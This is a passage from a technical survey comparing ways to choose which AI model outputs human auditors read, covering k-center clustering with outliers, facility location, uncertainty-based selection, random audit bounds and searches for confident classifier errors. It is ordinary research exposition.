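The program in *OverclusterDRG* (Bhardwaj, Dabas and Gupta, 2026) instead starts with k + z farthest-point picks, so that outliers can take up to z of them and still leave k. It then builds a set of k centres from these picks, each time adding the one that reduces the robust radius most. Finally, it tries swapping each centre for an unused pick and keeps any swap that helps.

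The first step works because k + z farthest-point picks have a radius of at most 2R, where R is the smallest possible robust radius for k centres and z uncovered outputs. The proof is similar to that of the factor of two. Suppose the radius were above 2R. Then the picks and the output farthest from them would be k + z + 1 outputs, all more than 2R apart. The best robust solution leaves at most z outputs uncovered, so at least k + 1 of these would be within R of its k centres. Two of them would share a centre and be at most 2R apart, which is a contradiction.

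An audit team can use this to work out how much to enlarge its budget to allow for the oddities. In the earlier example, suppose every output except the 800 oddities lies within distance 2 of one of 500 centres. Then 1,300 farthest-point audits (500 + 800) cover the whole pool within distance 4. If the harmful output is at least 5 from every harmless one, it will be among the outputs people read.

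Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the methods on three tables of numerical data. Each value below is the average ratio of a method's radius to a lower limit on the smallest possible radius, so a value of 1 would mean the method achieved the smallest possible radius.

| Method | Adult | Diabetes | Covertype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the z farthest at each step | 1.28 | 1.92 | 1.67 |
| Ding and colleagues' random choice | 1.24 | 1.23 | 1.21 |
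| Choose k from k + z picks | 1.15 | 1.16 | 1.17 |

The radius was much worse with fewer than z extra picks and levelled off at about z. In artificial data with 12 or more dimensions, it took up to about 2.5z extra picks to level off, so text embeddings may need more of them. The final choice of k centres has no proven guarantee, although the first step does. A team that can read all k + z picks doesn't need the later steps.

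### Choosing at random among the farthest

Ding and colleagues use randomness to keep the picks from all being outliers. Their program picks the first centre at random. At each later step, it lists the (1 + ε)z outputs farthest from the existing centres and picks one of them at random. At most z outputs on this list are outliers, so the chance of picking one that isn't is at least ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 1, the list has 2z outputs and this chance is at least one half.

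Picking an output that isn't an outlier brings the program closer to a good solution. Suppose every output on the list is more than 2R from every centre picked so far, where R is again the best robust radius. Two outputs in the same cluster of the best solution are at most 2R apart, so a new pick that isn't an outlier must come from a cluster with no earlier pick. Once each of the k clusters has a pick, every output except the z outliers is within 2R of a centre. If some output on the list is already within 2R of a centre, so is every output that isn't on the list, and at most (1 + ε)z outputs remain uncovered.

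In the seven-output example with k = 2, z = 1 and ε = 1, a run that starts at 0 picks either 12 or 30 as its second centre. If it picks 12, every output except the one at 30 is within 2 of a centre. If it picks 30, the radius is 10 even with two outputs left uncovered.

The chance that a whole run succeeds is at least:

$$\left(1-\frac{z}{n}\right)\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\right)^{k-1}$$

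With ε = 1, the second factor is 1/512 for 10 centres and less than 10<sup>−150</sup> for 500. Repeating the run helps only when there are few centres. Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of the pool are outliers, a 99% chance of success takes about 2,900 runs for 10 centres and about 10<sup>15</sup> for 50. *Faster Randomized and Deterministic k-Clustering on Graphs* (2026) adapts the method to networks, but its success probability falls in the same way as the number of centres grows.

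Ding and colleagues also give a version that makes several picks per step. With ε = 1 and a success probability of at least 80%, it needs about 5,600 centres to come within a factor of two of the best 500. With a budget of 500 audits, it could come within a factor of two of only the best 40 or so.

These guarantees are about covering the ordinary outputs, but the length of the list also lets auditors adjust how random the selection is. A list of one gives ordinary farthest-point selection, a list as long as the pool gives a series of random audits, and lengths in between are a compromise.

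In the example with 800 oddities, z = 800 and ε = 1 give a list of the 1,600 farthest outputs. An output that stays on the list for all 500 picks has about a 27% chance of being audited. The harmful output would have this chance too if it stayed on the list, whereas ordinary farthest-point selection was certain to miss it. About 215 of the 500 audits would go to oddities, instead of all 500. But a harmful output among the 800 most remote would also have only about a 27% chance, compared with at least 62.5% (500 out of 800) under ordinary selection if it didn't favour harmless outputs among those 800.

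This loss almost disappears when z is small compared with the budget. With z = 10 and ε = 1, the list has 20 outputs, and an output that stays on the list through 500 picks is practically certain to be audited.

*Greedy Strategy Works for k-Center Clustering with Outliers and Coreset Construction* (Ding, Yu and Wang, 2019) proves that the version that picks several outputs per step can leave out exactly z outputs as outliers if every cluster in the best solution has at least εz members, although the approximation factor rises from two to four. Ding, Yu and Wang consider this condition realistic because clusters are rarely much smaller than the number of outliers. In a search for rare harm, however, the dangerous clusters are likely to be much smaller. With 800 outliers and ε = 1, every cluster would need at least 800 members, but a dangerous one might have five.

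### Is choosing outliers a merit or a fault?

Sener and Savarese criticize a k-medoids method for missing the tails of the data. Axiotis and colleagues criticize farthest-point selection for choosing outliers, which they think makes a selection more diverse but less relevant. Both descriptions are accurate, and the methods differ because their objectives give different weight to large distances.

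Axiotis and colleagues raise each distance to a power before adding the distances up. A power of 1 gives the k-medoids type of objective and a power of 2 gives the k-means type. A large enough power makes the largest distance dominate the sum, so the objective becomes k-center. Recall the 100 outputs with 50 at position 0, 49 at position 4 and one at position 20. With two centres, the totals are:

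| Power | Centres at 0 and 4 | Centres at 0 and 20 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 196 | 0 and 4 |
| 2 | 256 | 784 | 0 and 4 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 3,136 | 0 and 20 |

With a power of 1 or 2, nobody reads the output at position 20. With a power of 3, its distance outweighs the combined distances of the 49 outputs at position 4. The right power depends on what people want the labels for.

Axiotis and colleagues are right when the goal is to estimate a rate, because a few remote outputs give little information about an average. Their method still samples remote items more often, and it uses weights to correct for this.

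Whether labels from the tails help training depends on what has already been labelled and whether the model can learn from them. They could add something new after an initial random sample like Sener and Savarese's. With a small budget and no such sample, a classifier might be trained on hundreds of oddities before a typical output. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) studied models that answer questions about images. They found that selection methods preferred some groups of examples that the models failed to learn, such as questions that require outside knowledge. Labels were more useful when the pool contained fewer of these examples. A harm classifier would probably also learn little from 500 labelled pieces of garbled text.

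For finding a first example of a rare harm, Sener and Savarese's objection to missing the tails is stronger than the objection to selecting outliers, although they were writing about training. The separated-group guarantee depends on reading remote outputs. The objection to outliers still matters when harmless oddities outnumber the available audits, or when the harm lies among ordinary outputs. But "relevance" is a poor reason to skip a remote output in a harm audit, because harmless and harmful outputs may look equally unusual in their measurements, and nobody knows which are relevant until someone reads them.

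## Labels used for training: results against other ways of choosing

Researchers can measure directly whether outliers help or hurt training. They train the same model several times, with the same number of labels each time, but choose the items to label in different ways. They then compare the model's accuracy on new data. The usual baseline is random choice. Most of these experiments simulate the labelling. They take a dataset that already has labels, hide the labels, and reveal only those for the items each method selects. This lets researchers compare many methods without paying anyone to label.

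### Early success with images

Sener and Savarese tested k-center selection on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and on SVHN, which contains digits from house numbers. They began with a random set of labelled images, added more in rounds, and retrained a VGG-16 image classifier from scratch after each round. They averaged the accuracy over five random starting sets. The labels came with the datasets.

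The paper's method, using the exact search, was more accurate than every alternative in every experiment. On CIFAR-100, plain farthest-point selection also beat the other alternatives.

One of the alternatives had the unfair advantage of using every image's true label, which it used to favour images on which the current classifier had a high loss. Random choice still beat it, and Sener and Savarese again attribute this to the similarity of the images in each batch.

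The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100. Sener and Savarese point out that the bound in their Theorem 1 gets worse as the number of classes grows, but it is usually too loose to predict accuracy. A more important reason may be that the same budget provides a tenth as many labels per class with 100 classes as with 10.

### Why k-center does badly with few labels

Later researchers found that k-center selection, which many of them call "Coreset", often fails to beat random choice when labels are scarce. *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens* compares three budgets on CIFAR-10. With 100 labels chosen from scratch, k-center did worse than a new method, ProbCover. With 1,000 random labels and 1,000 selected ones, it was not significantly better than random choice. With 5,000 of each, as in Sener and Savarese's experiments, it was better than random choice.

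The paper also shows k-center choosing from 600 points in a plane, where its first five picks are all outliers. This is not a problem if thousands more picks follow, but a classifier trained on only five labels needs typical examples.

ProbCover turns the k-center problem around. Instead of covering every output with the smallest possible radius, it fixes a radius δ and covers as many outputs as it can:

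$$\max_{S \subseteq X,\ |S| = k}\ \ \frac{1}{n}\,\Big|\{x \in X : \min_{s \in S} d(x,s) \le \delta\}\Big|$$

The program repeatedly picks the output with the most uncovered outputs within δ of it. This greedy method covers at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) as many outputs as the best selection of the same size.

In the earlier example, 50 of the 100 outputs are at position 0, 49 are at position 4 and one is at position 20. With δ = 1 and a budget of two, ProbCover picks one output at 0 and one at 4, which covers 99 outputs. The best k-center solutions pick the output at 20 and one at either 0 or 4. If the outputs at 0 and 4 belong to different classes and each unlabelled output gets the label of its nearest labelled one, picking outputs at 0 and 20 mislabels all 49 outputs at 4. Picking outputs at 0 and 4 mislabels at most one output, the one at 20.

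The earlier bound on wrong labels explains the difference. It adds the amounts by which coverage and purity fall short of 100%. Covering all 100 outputs with two centres requires a δ of 4. At that distance, only the output at 20 has no differently labelled neighbour, so purity is 1% and the bound is 99%. With δ = 1, coverage is 99%, purity is 100% and the bound is 1%. When the budget is large, a small δ can cover everything, so minimising the radius makes sense again.

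ProbCover needs a value for δ before anyone has labelled anything. To choose one, it divides the pool into as many clusters as there are classes, treats the clusters as labels, and takes the largest δ at which at least 95% of the items share a cluster with everything within δ of them. An audit team could not follow this procedure directly, because it doesn't know how many kinds of harm its pool contains.

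With about one label per class, ProbCover clearly beat the other methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two larger image datasets. Its advantage depended on a good embedding, and accuracy fell considerably when ProbCover compared raw pixel colours instead. Smaller values of δ worked better as the budget grew. In the test that ended with 10,000 labels, ProbCover did worst of the methods compared.

### Facility location and prompts for a language model

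Bhatt and colleagues tested k-center for choosing prompts, where each label is a whole written response and therefore expensive. They selected 20,000, 30,000 or 45,000 prompts from a pool of 99,000 in FLAN V2, a collection of instructions with responses. They then trained LLaMA-2 7B on the selected prompts and the dataset's existing responses.

Besides k-center, they tried an objective called facility location, which adds up similarities over the whole pool:

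$$\max_{S \subseteq X,\ |S| = k}\ \ \sum_{x \in X}\ \max_{s \in S}\ w(x,s), \qquad w(x,s) = e^{-d(x,s)^2/\gamma}$$

The similarity w is 1 for identical outputs and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate controlled by γ. The greedy method has the same 63% guarantee here as it does for ProbCover.

In the example with 100 outputs, let γ be 16, so two outputs at distance 4 have a similarity of about 0.37. Centres at 0 and 4 give a total similarity of about 99. Centres at 0 and 20 give 50 + 49 × 0.37 + 1, or about 69. A lone remote output adds at most about 1 to the total, however far away it is. Facility location therefore doesn't choose outliers until it has covered the larger groups well.

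The table shows the trained models' scores on two tests for each number of labels. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard consists of 23 difficult reasoning tasks.

| Test and method | 20,000 | 30,000 | 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, random | 44.33 | 44.91 | 45.99 |
| MMLU, k-center | 43.77 | 46.14 | 46.27 |
| MMLU, facility location | 45.08 | 47.12 | 47.63 |
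| BIG-Bench Hard, random | 38.95 | 39.42 | 39.44 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, k-center | 37.44 | 38.35 | 38.60 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, facility location | 38.33 | 41.12 | 41.30 |

On BIG-Bench Hard, k-center scored below random choice at all three budgets. With 20,000 labels, it scored slightly below the model before training (37.66). On MMLU, it scored below random choice at the smallest budget and above it at the other two. Most of these gaps are small compared with the noise between training runs. Only k-center's lead on MMLU at 30,000 labels and its deficit on BIG-Bench Hard at 20,000 are about two standard errors or more.

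Facility location did better than k-center in all six comparisons and better than random choice in five. Training on 45,000 labels chosen by facility location roughly matched or beat training on 90,000 chosen at random, which scored 47.76 on MMLU and 40.49 on BIG-Bench Hard. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that facility location halves the cost of labelling.

The result depends on γ, which they chose without using labels. If γ is too large, a few picks are similar to everything and later picks add almost nothing to the total. If it is too small, no output is similar to any other, and all selections look equally good. They kept values at which each new pick, up to 45,000, added a fairly steady amount. The method beat random choice on both tests with all four values they tried in that range.

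They also added an uncertainty term to the facility location objective. With 45,000 labels, this scored 46.26 on MMLU, between facility location alone (47.63) and uncertainty alone (45.31).

### Moving from coverage to uncertainty

Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024), in *Uncertainty Herding*, combine the two more carefully. They start from the observation that methods based on coverage do best with few labels and methods based on uncertainty do best with many. A team usually can't tell in advance whether its budget counts as small or large, because this depends on the data and the model. Their objective weights each output by the current model's uncertainty about it, U(x):

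$$\max_{S}\ \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in X} U(x)\ \max_{s \in S}\ w(x,s)$$

If the uncertainty U is the same for every output, the method is facility location. If w is so narrow that each pick covers only itself, the method picks the outputs with the highest uncertainty. The program moves between these extremes by adjusting two settings after each round of labels.

The first setting corrects the model's confidence. The program trains the model on some of the labels and compares its confidence with its accuracy on the rest. A model trained on few labels is usually overconfident, so the correction lowers its confidence about everything, which makes all the uncertainties nearly equal. The second setting is the width of w, which the program sets to the smallest distance between any two labelled outputs. This distance shrinks as labels accumulate.

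Suppose the model's uncertainty is 0.2 for each of 50 near-identical outputs and 0.9 for one isolated output. With a wide w, picking one of the 50 adds 50 × 0.2 = 10 to the sum, while picking the isolated output adds 0.9. If w is narrow enough to separate the near-identical outputs, picking one of them adds only 0.2, which is less than the 0.9 from the isolated output.

Bae and colleagues tested this on five image datasets, using the existing labels, and compared it with k-center and other methods. The table shows some of the results as average differences from random choice, in percentage points of accuracy. "Margin" is an uncertainty method that picks the images for which the model's two most likely answers are closest in probability. "Coverage alone" is MaxHerding, which uses the same objective with equal weights.

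| Method | CIFAR-10, small budget | CIFAR-10, medium | CIFAR-10, large | CIFAR-100, small | CIFAR-100, medium | CIFAR-100, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-center | −2.7 | −13 | −10 | −4.5 | −11 | −9.6 |
| Margin | −0.4 | −0.1 | +2.5 | −0.3 | −0.4 | +1.1 |
| Coverage alone | +5.0 | +6.2 | +0.1 | +4.1 | +2.8 | −2.2 |
| Uncertainty Herding | +5.5 | +7.8 | +3.0 | +5.5 | +4.3 | +2.1 |

Uncertainty Herding had the best average in all 13 combinations of dataset and budget. This depended on its automatic adjustment, since with fixed settings it did worse than coverage alone at small budgets and worse than Margin at large ones.

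k-center was below random choice in all 13 combinations, by between 1.4 and 13 points. This contradicts the finding in *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens* that k-center beats random choice on CIFAR-10 when the budget is large. In that experiment, as in Sener and Savarese's, the program measured distances with the features of a classifier that had already learned from thousands of random labels. The random labels also guaranteed that the final training set contained many ordinary images. Either fact could explain the better result, but neither paper set out to separate them.

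Training a harm classifier on 500 labels is probably closer to the small-budget experiments, so these results favour facility location or Uncertainty Herding over farthest-point selection. A team that has already run a farthest-point audit could also label some randomly chosen outputs before training, so that the training data also includes typical outputs.

### Usefulness with minimum spacing

Fahrbach, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *GIST*, also spread the picks out, but give some items more weight than others. Their objective adds the total usefulness of the picks, for example the model's uncertainty about them, to the smallest distance between any two picks. Zadimoghaddam and Fahrbach (2026), in *Introducing GIST*, explain that GIST combines the two because choosing by spacing alone can select varied but irrelevant items, while choosing by usefulness alone can select a tight cluster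 of redundant ones.

GIST chooses a spacing and repeatedly picks the most useful item that is at least that far from every earlier pick. It repeats this for many spacings and keeps the selection with the highest total. Suppose four items lie at 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 1, with usefulness 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. The budget is two items, and the total is their combined usefulness plus the distance between them. Choosing by usefulness alone gives the items at 0 and 0.1, for a total of 1.7 + 0.1 = 1.8. Farthest-point selection starting from 0 adds the item at 1, for a total of 1.0 + 1 = 2.0. With a spacing of 0.5, GIST picks the items at 0 and 0.8, for a total of 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.3, the highest possible.

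The proof of GIST's guarantee is much like the one for farthest-point selection. Suppose the items in the best selection are all at least d apart, and the program tries a spacing slightly below d/2. By the triangle inequality, no pick can be closer than this spacing to two items of the best selection. Each pick therefore rules out at most one of them, and it is at least as useful as the item it rules out, because otherwise the program would have picked that item instead. In total, the program's picks are at least as useful as the best selection, with almost half the spacing.

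The program also considers the two items that are farthest apart. The better of these options is guaranteed to reach nearly two thirds of the best possible total. If an item is less useful when similar items are already selected, the guarantee falls to nearly one half. Fahrbach and colleagues prove that no fast method can guarantee more than about 0.56 of the best possible total in that case, unless P equals NP.

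The GIST paper tests its method on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labelled images in 1,000 classes. A classifier trained on a random tenth of the images provided the uncertainties and embeddings. GIST then selected between 30% and 90% of the dataset in one step, and a new classifier was trained on the selection. The labels already existed, so the aim was to save computing time.

The experiment's version of k-center used measured distances only between each image and its ten nearest neighbours, and treated all other pairs as very far apart. This version beat random choice at six of the seven budgets. With half the images, its accuracy was 73.09%, compared with 71.05% for random choice, 72.33% for Margin and 73.14% for GIST. With 30% of the images, its lead over random choice was only 0.4 points. At every budget, the most accurate classifier came from one of the two versions of GIST.

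K-center may have done well here because the budgets were large. Thirty percent of ImageNet is nearly 400,000 images, so even if k-center picked tens of thousands of odd images, most of the budget would still go to ordinary ones. In an audit of 500 outputs, odd ones could use up the whole budget.

GIST also gives up the limit on how far an unread output can be from a read one. It selects the most useful items that are far enough apart, so it may never select a remote item with low usefulness. If a team measured usefulness by a judge's harm score, a remote output that the judge wrongly scored as harmless could go unread.

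### Coverage as matching proportions

In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) also find that coverage matters for training language models, but they use "coverage" in a different sense. They first tested five scores that measure how difficult a training example is, such as how low a probability the model assigns to its text. They trained Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on between 1% and 75% of three sets of multiple-choice questions. Random choice was consistently competitive with selecting the most difficult examples, and often better. In the abstract that ICLR 2026 lists, they claim that difficulty scores always fall behind random choice on generative tasks, but in the full paper they claim only that the scores often fail to beat it.

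To explain this, Pandia and colleagues divided the examples into clusters and compared each cluster's share of the selection with its share of the whole dataset. They measured the mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical shares to about 0.69 when the selection and the dataset have no cluster in common. Random choice always had the smallest mismatch. Across models and datasets, the rank correlation between mismatch and accuracy was between −0.71 and −0.90, so selections that matched the dataset better tended to train more accurate models.

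Farthest-point selection would usually do badly on this measure. In the earlier pool of 99,000 pieces of cooking advice and 1,000 odd responses, it used 450 of 500 audits on the odd ones. If the cooking advice is one cluster and the odd responses are another, the mismatch is about 0.50, even though the covering radius may be excellent. Evidence that "coverage" helps training therefore supports farthest-point selection only if "coverage" means a small covering radius.

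Pandia and colleagues then turned their explanation into a selection method. It makes as many clusters as there are examples to select and takes one example at random from each. They compared it with the difficulty scores, random choice and a method that balances difficulty with diversity, but not with k-center, which they mention only as earlier work. On the question sets, the clustering method did about as well as random choice and occasionally better. On Tülu 3, a much more varied collection of training examples, it beat all the other methods at small budgets.

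The method also doesn't save labels, because it embeds each question together with its answer, so the answers must exist before selection starts. A team could embed the questions alone, as Bhatt and colleagues did with prompts, but the results might differ.

### Choosing responses for preference training

Developers also train chatbots on preferences by showing the model better and worse responses to the same prompt. A common method pairs the best response to each prompt with the worst. *AMPO* uses the best response and several bad ones, so it needs a way to choose which bad ones to include.

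The simplest way to choose bad examples is to take the lowest-rated responses, but these may all fail in the same way. Suppose the three lowest-rated responses to a medical question are near-identical refusals, and slightly better-rated ones recommend a wrong dose or invent a study. Training on the bottom three teaches the model not to refuse but shows it neither of the other errors. AMPO's clustering version divides the responses into as many clusters as it needs bad examples and takes the lowest-rated response from each. In this example, it could take one refusal, one wrong dose and one invented study.

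In the experiments, Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote 32 responses to each prompt, and a reward model rated all of them. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat a comparison model's on two tests of open-ended questions. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are corrected for answer length.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 26.9 |
| Best and worst response | 47.6 | 34.6 |
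| Best response and the lowest-rated ones | 50.8 | 35.3 |
| Best response and the worst from each cluster | 52.4 | 39.4 |

The last two rows show the effect of variety most fairly, because both versions use several bad responses per prompt. Choosing from different clusters raised the win rate by 1.6 points on one test and 4.1 on the other.

AMPO calls this version "Coreset", but it uses k-means clusters, and the paper does not include k-center in its comparison. The reward model rated every response before selection, so the method reduces the training data but not the number of ratings. That would be a serious drawback if people had to supply the ratings.

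### High accuracy with the harmful output unread

These experiments all measure average performance after training, and a method can do well on that measure while missing the one output an audit is meant to find. Suppose that in the pool of 100 outputs, the ones at positions 0 and 4 are two harmless kinds and the one at 20 is dangerous. A classifier that copies the nearest label is 99% accurate with centres at 0 and 4, but its only error is the dangerous output, which nobody has read. Moving the second centre to 20 lowers accuracy to 51%, but ensures that someone reads the dangerous output. The first selection would still rank far above the second in a comparison of training methods.

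This problem is hard to see in the datasets because they contain few rare categories. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for instance, have the same number of images in every class. The language model tests measure knowledge, reasoning and answer quality, and a model's score would barely change if its training data left out five examples of some unusual harm.

None of these studies counted how many rare harmful items each method selected. k-center's poor results are a good reason not to use it alone to train a classifier on a small budget, but they are weak evidence against using it to search for harm. He and Carbonell's experiments on rare categories used a more relevant measure, the number of items people must label before they find the first member of a rare class.

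## Finding and counting failures: combining kinds of audit and checking the result

Random audits are the natural baseline for a search, as they are for training. Their chance of finding a harmful output depends only on how many the pool contains, not on where those outputs lie or how good the embedding is.

### What random audits can find

Suppose 20 of 100,000 outputs are harmful. Each has a 99.5% chance of escaping 500 random audits, so all 20 escape with a probability of about 0.995<sup>20</sup>, or 90.5%. The chance of finding at least one is therefore 9.5%. With h harmful outputs in a pool of n and m random audits, the chance is approximately:

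$$1-\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)^{h}$$

| Harmful outputs in a pool of 100,000 | Chance that 500 random audits find one | Random audits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 95,000 |
| 20 | 9.5% | 13,900 |
| 100 | 39% | 2,950 |
| 600 | 95% | 500 |

A common shortcut estimates the number of audits needed by dividing 3 by the rate of harm. For a rate of 20 in 100,000, this gives 15,000 audits. That is right for an endless stream of outputs but slightly too many for a pool where nobody reads the same output twice.

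The same problem occurs in experiments. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a method that makes a model's rare failures more common before looking for them. With the same number of labels, direct sampling found no failures for most of the failure types being measured.

As the last row of the table shows, 500 random audits would find at least one harmful output 95% of the time if the pool contained 600. A team that finds none can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that at most about 600 outputs, or 0.6% of the pool, are harmful. If m random audits find no harmful outputs, the 95% upper limit on the harmful share is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/m</sup>, or roughly 3/m.

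This is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which gives exact limits on a rate from the number of failures in a random sample. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the two-sided version, which gives 0.74% instead of 0.6% because it splits the 5% chance of error between an upper and a lower limit. The lower limit is 0 when people find no harmful outputs in the sample, so that result is also consistent with a pool with none.

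These limits assume that the team fixed the number of audits in advance. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) warns that such guarantees may not hold if the team decides when to stop based on the results. For example, a team could keep reading random outputs until it had seen 500 harmless ones in a row, then claim a rate below 0.6%. If the true rate were 0.7%, the claim would be false, but the team would still reach such a run after about 4,600 audits on average.

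*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit on the chance that the next output shows a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The limit stays valid however often a team checks it and whenever the team stops. The classic Good–Turing estimate of this chance divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of audits. If 500 random audits reveal six kinds of failure once each, the estimate is 6/500, or 1.2%. On records of real coding-agent sessions, the new limit was tighter than a Good–Turing limit adjusted for repeated checks.

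The team decides what counts as a new kind of failure. Li and colleagues suggest, for instance, counting a failure as new if the fixes made so far would not prevent it. But the tested inputs must be drawn at random from the system's expected use, or come from a distribution that differs from that use in a known way, so farthest-point picks don't qualify.

### Why farthest-point audits don't give a rate

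In the cooking-advice example, 9% of the farthest-point audits found harm, although the true rate was 0.1%. A version a tenth of the size makes it easier to see whether a correction could help. Of its 10,000 outputs, 9,900 are harmless cooking advice and 100 are oddities, ten of them harmful. Farthest-point selection uses 45 of the 50 audits on the oddities.

An obvious correction is to weight each centre by the number of outputs closest to it. Suppose five of the 45 odd centres are harmful. Each odd centre represents about 2.2 oddities, so the weighted count is about 11 harmful outputs, or 0.11%, which is very close to the true rate.

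The correction works here because all the harm is among the oddities, where each centre has a small weight. The other five centres each represent 1,980 pieces of cooking advice. If one of those pieces were harmful, it should add 0.01 percentage points to the estimate, but it would add almost 20 if it happened to be a centre and nothing otherwise.

Weighting by group size assumes that every unread output has the same label as its nearest centre. Farthest-point centres tend to lie at the edges of groups, so they may differ from typical members in the same way each time. Rerunning the method from another starting point wouldn't remove any resulting error. The estimate also has no standard error, because the centres weren't chosen at random.

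A valid correction needs to know each output's chance of selection. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, use a standard formula that combines a model's prediction for every text with human labels for some of them:

$$\tilde{Y} = g + \frac{S}{\pi}\,(Y - g)$$

Here g is the model's prediction for an output and Y is the human label. S is 1 if a person read the output and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the output was selected. Suppose a harmful output gets a score of 0.1 from the judge and has a 5% chance of selection. If someone reads it, the corrected value is 0.1 + 20 × 0.9 = 18.1. If nobody does, it is 0.1. The average over many possible samples is 0.05 × 18.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 1, which is the correct label even though the judge's score was far too low.

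The formula requires π, an output's chance of selection, to be above 0 for every output. Once the starting output and the rule for ties are fixed, farthest-point selection always picks the same outputs, so each π is either 0 or 1. People never label the outputs with a π of 0, so an audit that selects this way can't correct the judge's errors on them.

A team can still use the groups around the centres by drawing its audits at random within each group. If a group of 2,000 outputs gets ten audits, each output has a 0.5% chance of being selected. Random draws lose the original centres' covering radius, and the estimates are less precise if small groups get too many audits, as in the earlier comparison of equal and proportional shares.

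Knowing each output's chance of being audited doesn't make an estimate precise either. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 of 100,000 outputs a high risk score. A team audits 400 outputs, chosen at random: one in ten of the high-risk group and one in 330 of the rest. It finds 20 harmful outputs in the first group and one in the second. The first 20 count as 200 and the last one counts as 330, so the estimate is 530 harmful outputs, or 0.53%, and more than half of it comes from a single label. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate* reports the same instability in its experiments. When its amplified samples contained few of the failures that really occur, estimates weighted this way were far below the true count, or far above it if one rare failure appeared once.

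Better predictions help because they leave less for the weights to correct. Wang and Li tested this on texts about opinion, hate speech and protest events. After this kind of correction, using language models' probabilities for each category instead of only the most likely category reduced the error of their estimates by 3% to 21%. An audit team should therefore keep a judge's probability as well as its verdict.

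### When choosing deliberately improves a measurement

Deliberate selection can reduce the number of examples a measurement needs if the selection rule is designed for the quantity being measured. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) distinguish such measurement from red teaming, which tries to provoke failures without estimating how common they are. They measured how much better a hate-speech detector works on comments about some demographic groups than on comments about others.

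Their program trains two substitute models that match all the detector's answers so far, one with the largest possible gap between the groups and one with the smallest. It then queries the detector on the comments where the two substitutes disagree most, because those answers narrow the range of possible gaps fastest. Getting within 0.02 of the true gap took 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for random sampling within groups. Getting within 0.05 took 80 queries instead of 452.

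The first result is the most favourable, and the researchers had built a large bias into that detector. When they tested how GPT-4.1-mini identifies people's professions from biographies, the method took 340 queries instead of 1,748 at one level of precision and 148 instead of 212 at the other. The comments and biographies already had correct labels, so the method saved queries to the system, not human labels.

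In *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (2025), Zouhar, Cui and Sachan looked for ways to rank translation systems with fewer human ratings. One of their methods selects source texts that different systems translate differently, since raters can't tell which system is better from identical translations. With equal numbers of texts from each subject area, the resulting rankings agreed with the full human ranking 92.9% of the time, compared with 91.3% for random choice. They report needing about 70% as many ratings for the same result.

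This "diversity" is between several systems' outputs for one input, not between the selected items. In preliminary experiments, Zouhar and colleagues found that also making the selected texts differ from one another didn't improve the rankings. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues propose seven ways to choose the items that people label when checking an automatic judge against them. They report up to 41% better precision than random choice in measuring agreement. None of these results is about rare harm, but all three suggest that a team should first decide exactly what it is measuring.

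### Searches for confident errors

When an automatic judge's confidence in its verdict is low, people know to check the output. High-confidence errors are more worrying. Researchers call these "unknown unknowns" and began designing searches for them about ten years ago.

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, give the example of a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. It learns to tell dogs from cats by colour, so it confidently calls a white dog a cat. Their method assumes that such errors cluster and that the available features can distinguish the clusters. Otherwise, they say, no method can beat a blind search.

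The program first groups predictions with similar features and similar confidence. It audits one prediction from each group, then repeatedly chooses the group with the highest sum of average reward so far and a bonus for rarely tried groups. This is called a bandit method, after slot machines. If the white dogs form a group, the program finds an error there, returns often, and moves on when the group runs out.

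Lakkaraju and colleagues tested this on film-review sentences, Amazon reviews, and pictures of cats and dogs. They considered only predictions with confidence above 65% and audited a fifth of them. The bandit did better than auditing at random, auditing the least confident predictions, and two methods that selected the items farthest from the classifier's training data.

One of those two resembles farthest-point selection because it ranks items by their distance to the nearest training example. But it takes the top of the list without updating the distances after each pick, so it can select many near-copies of the same oddity. The comparison gave one point for each error found and subtracted 0.2 points for each picture reviewed. Finding 20 almost identical white dogs therefore earned 16 points, which favours a method that returns to the same group.

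Bansal and Weld (2018) objected to this scoring and proposed one that rewards errors spread over the whole pool. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, give it as:

$$U = \sum_{x \in X} c_x \max_{q \in E} \mathrm{sim}(x, q)$$

E is the set of errors people have found, c<sub>x</sub> is the classifier's confidence about item x, and sim(x, q) is the similarity of x to the error q. This is almost the facility location objective, but it gives more weight to confident predictions and uses only the errors in E as centres. Bansal and Weld's program estimates each item's chance of being an error and picks the item with the highest expected gain.

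Maurer and Bennette then compared this search with auditing the least confident predictions first. They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 items from each of Bansal and Weld's four datasets and allowed 100 audits per sample. The simpler method, auditing by confidence, had the higher median on Bansal and Weld's own score for all four datasets.

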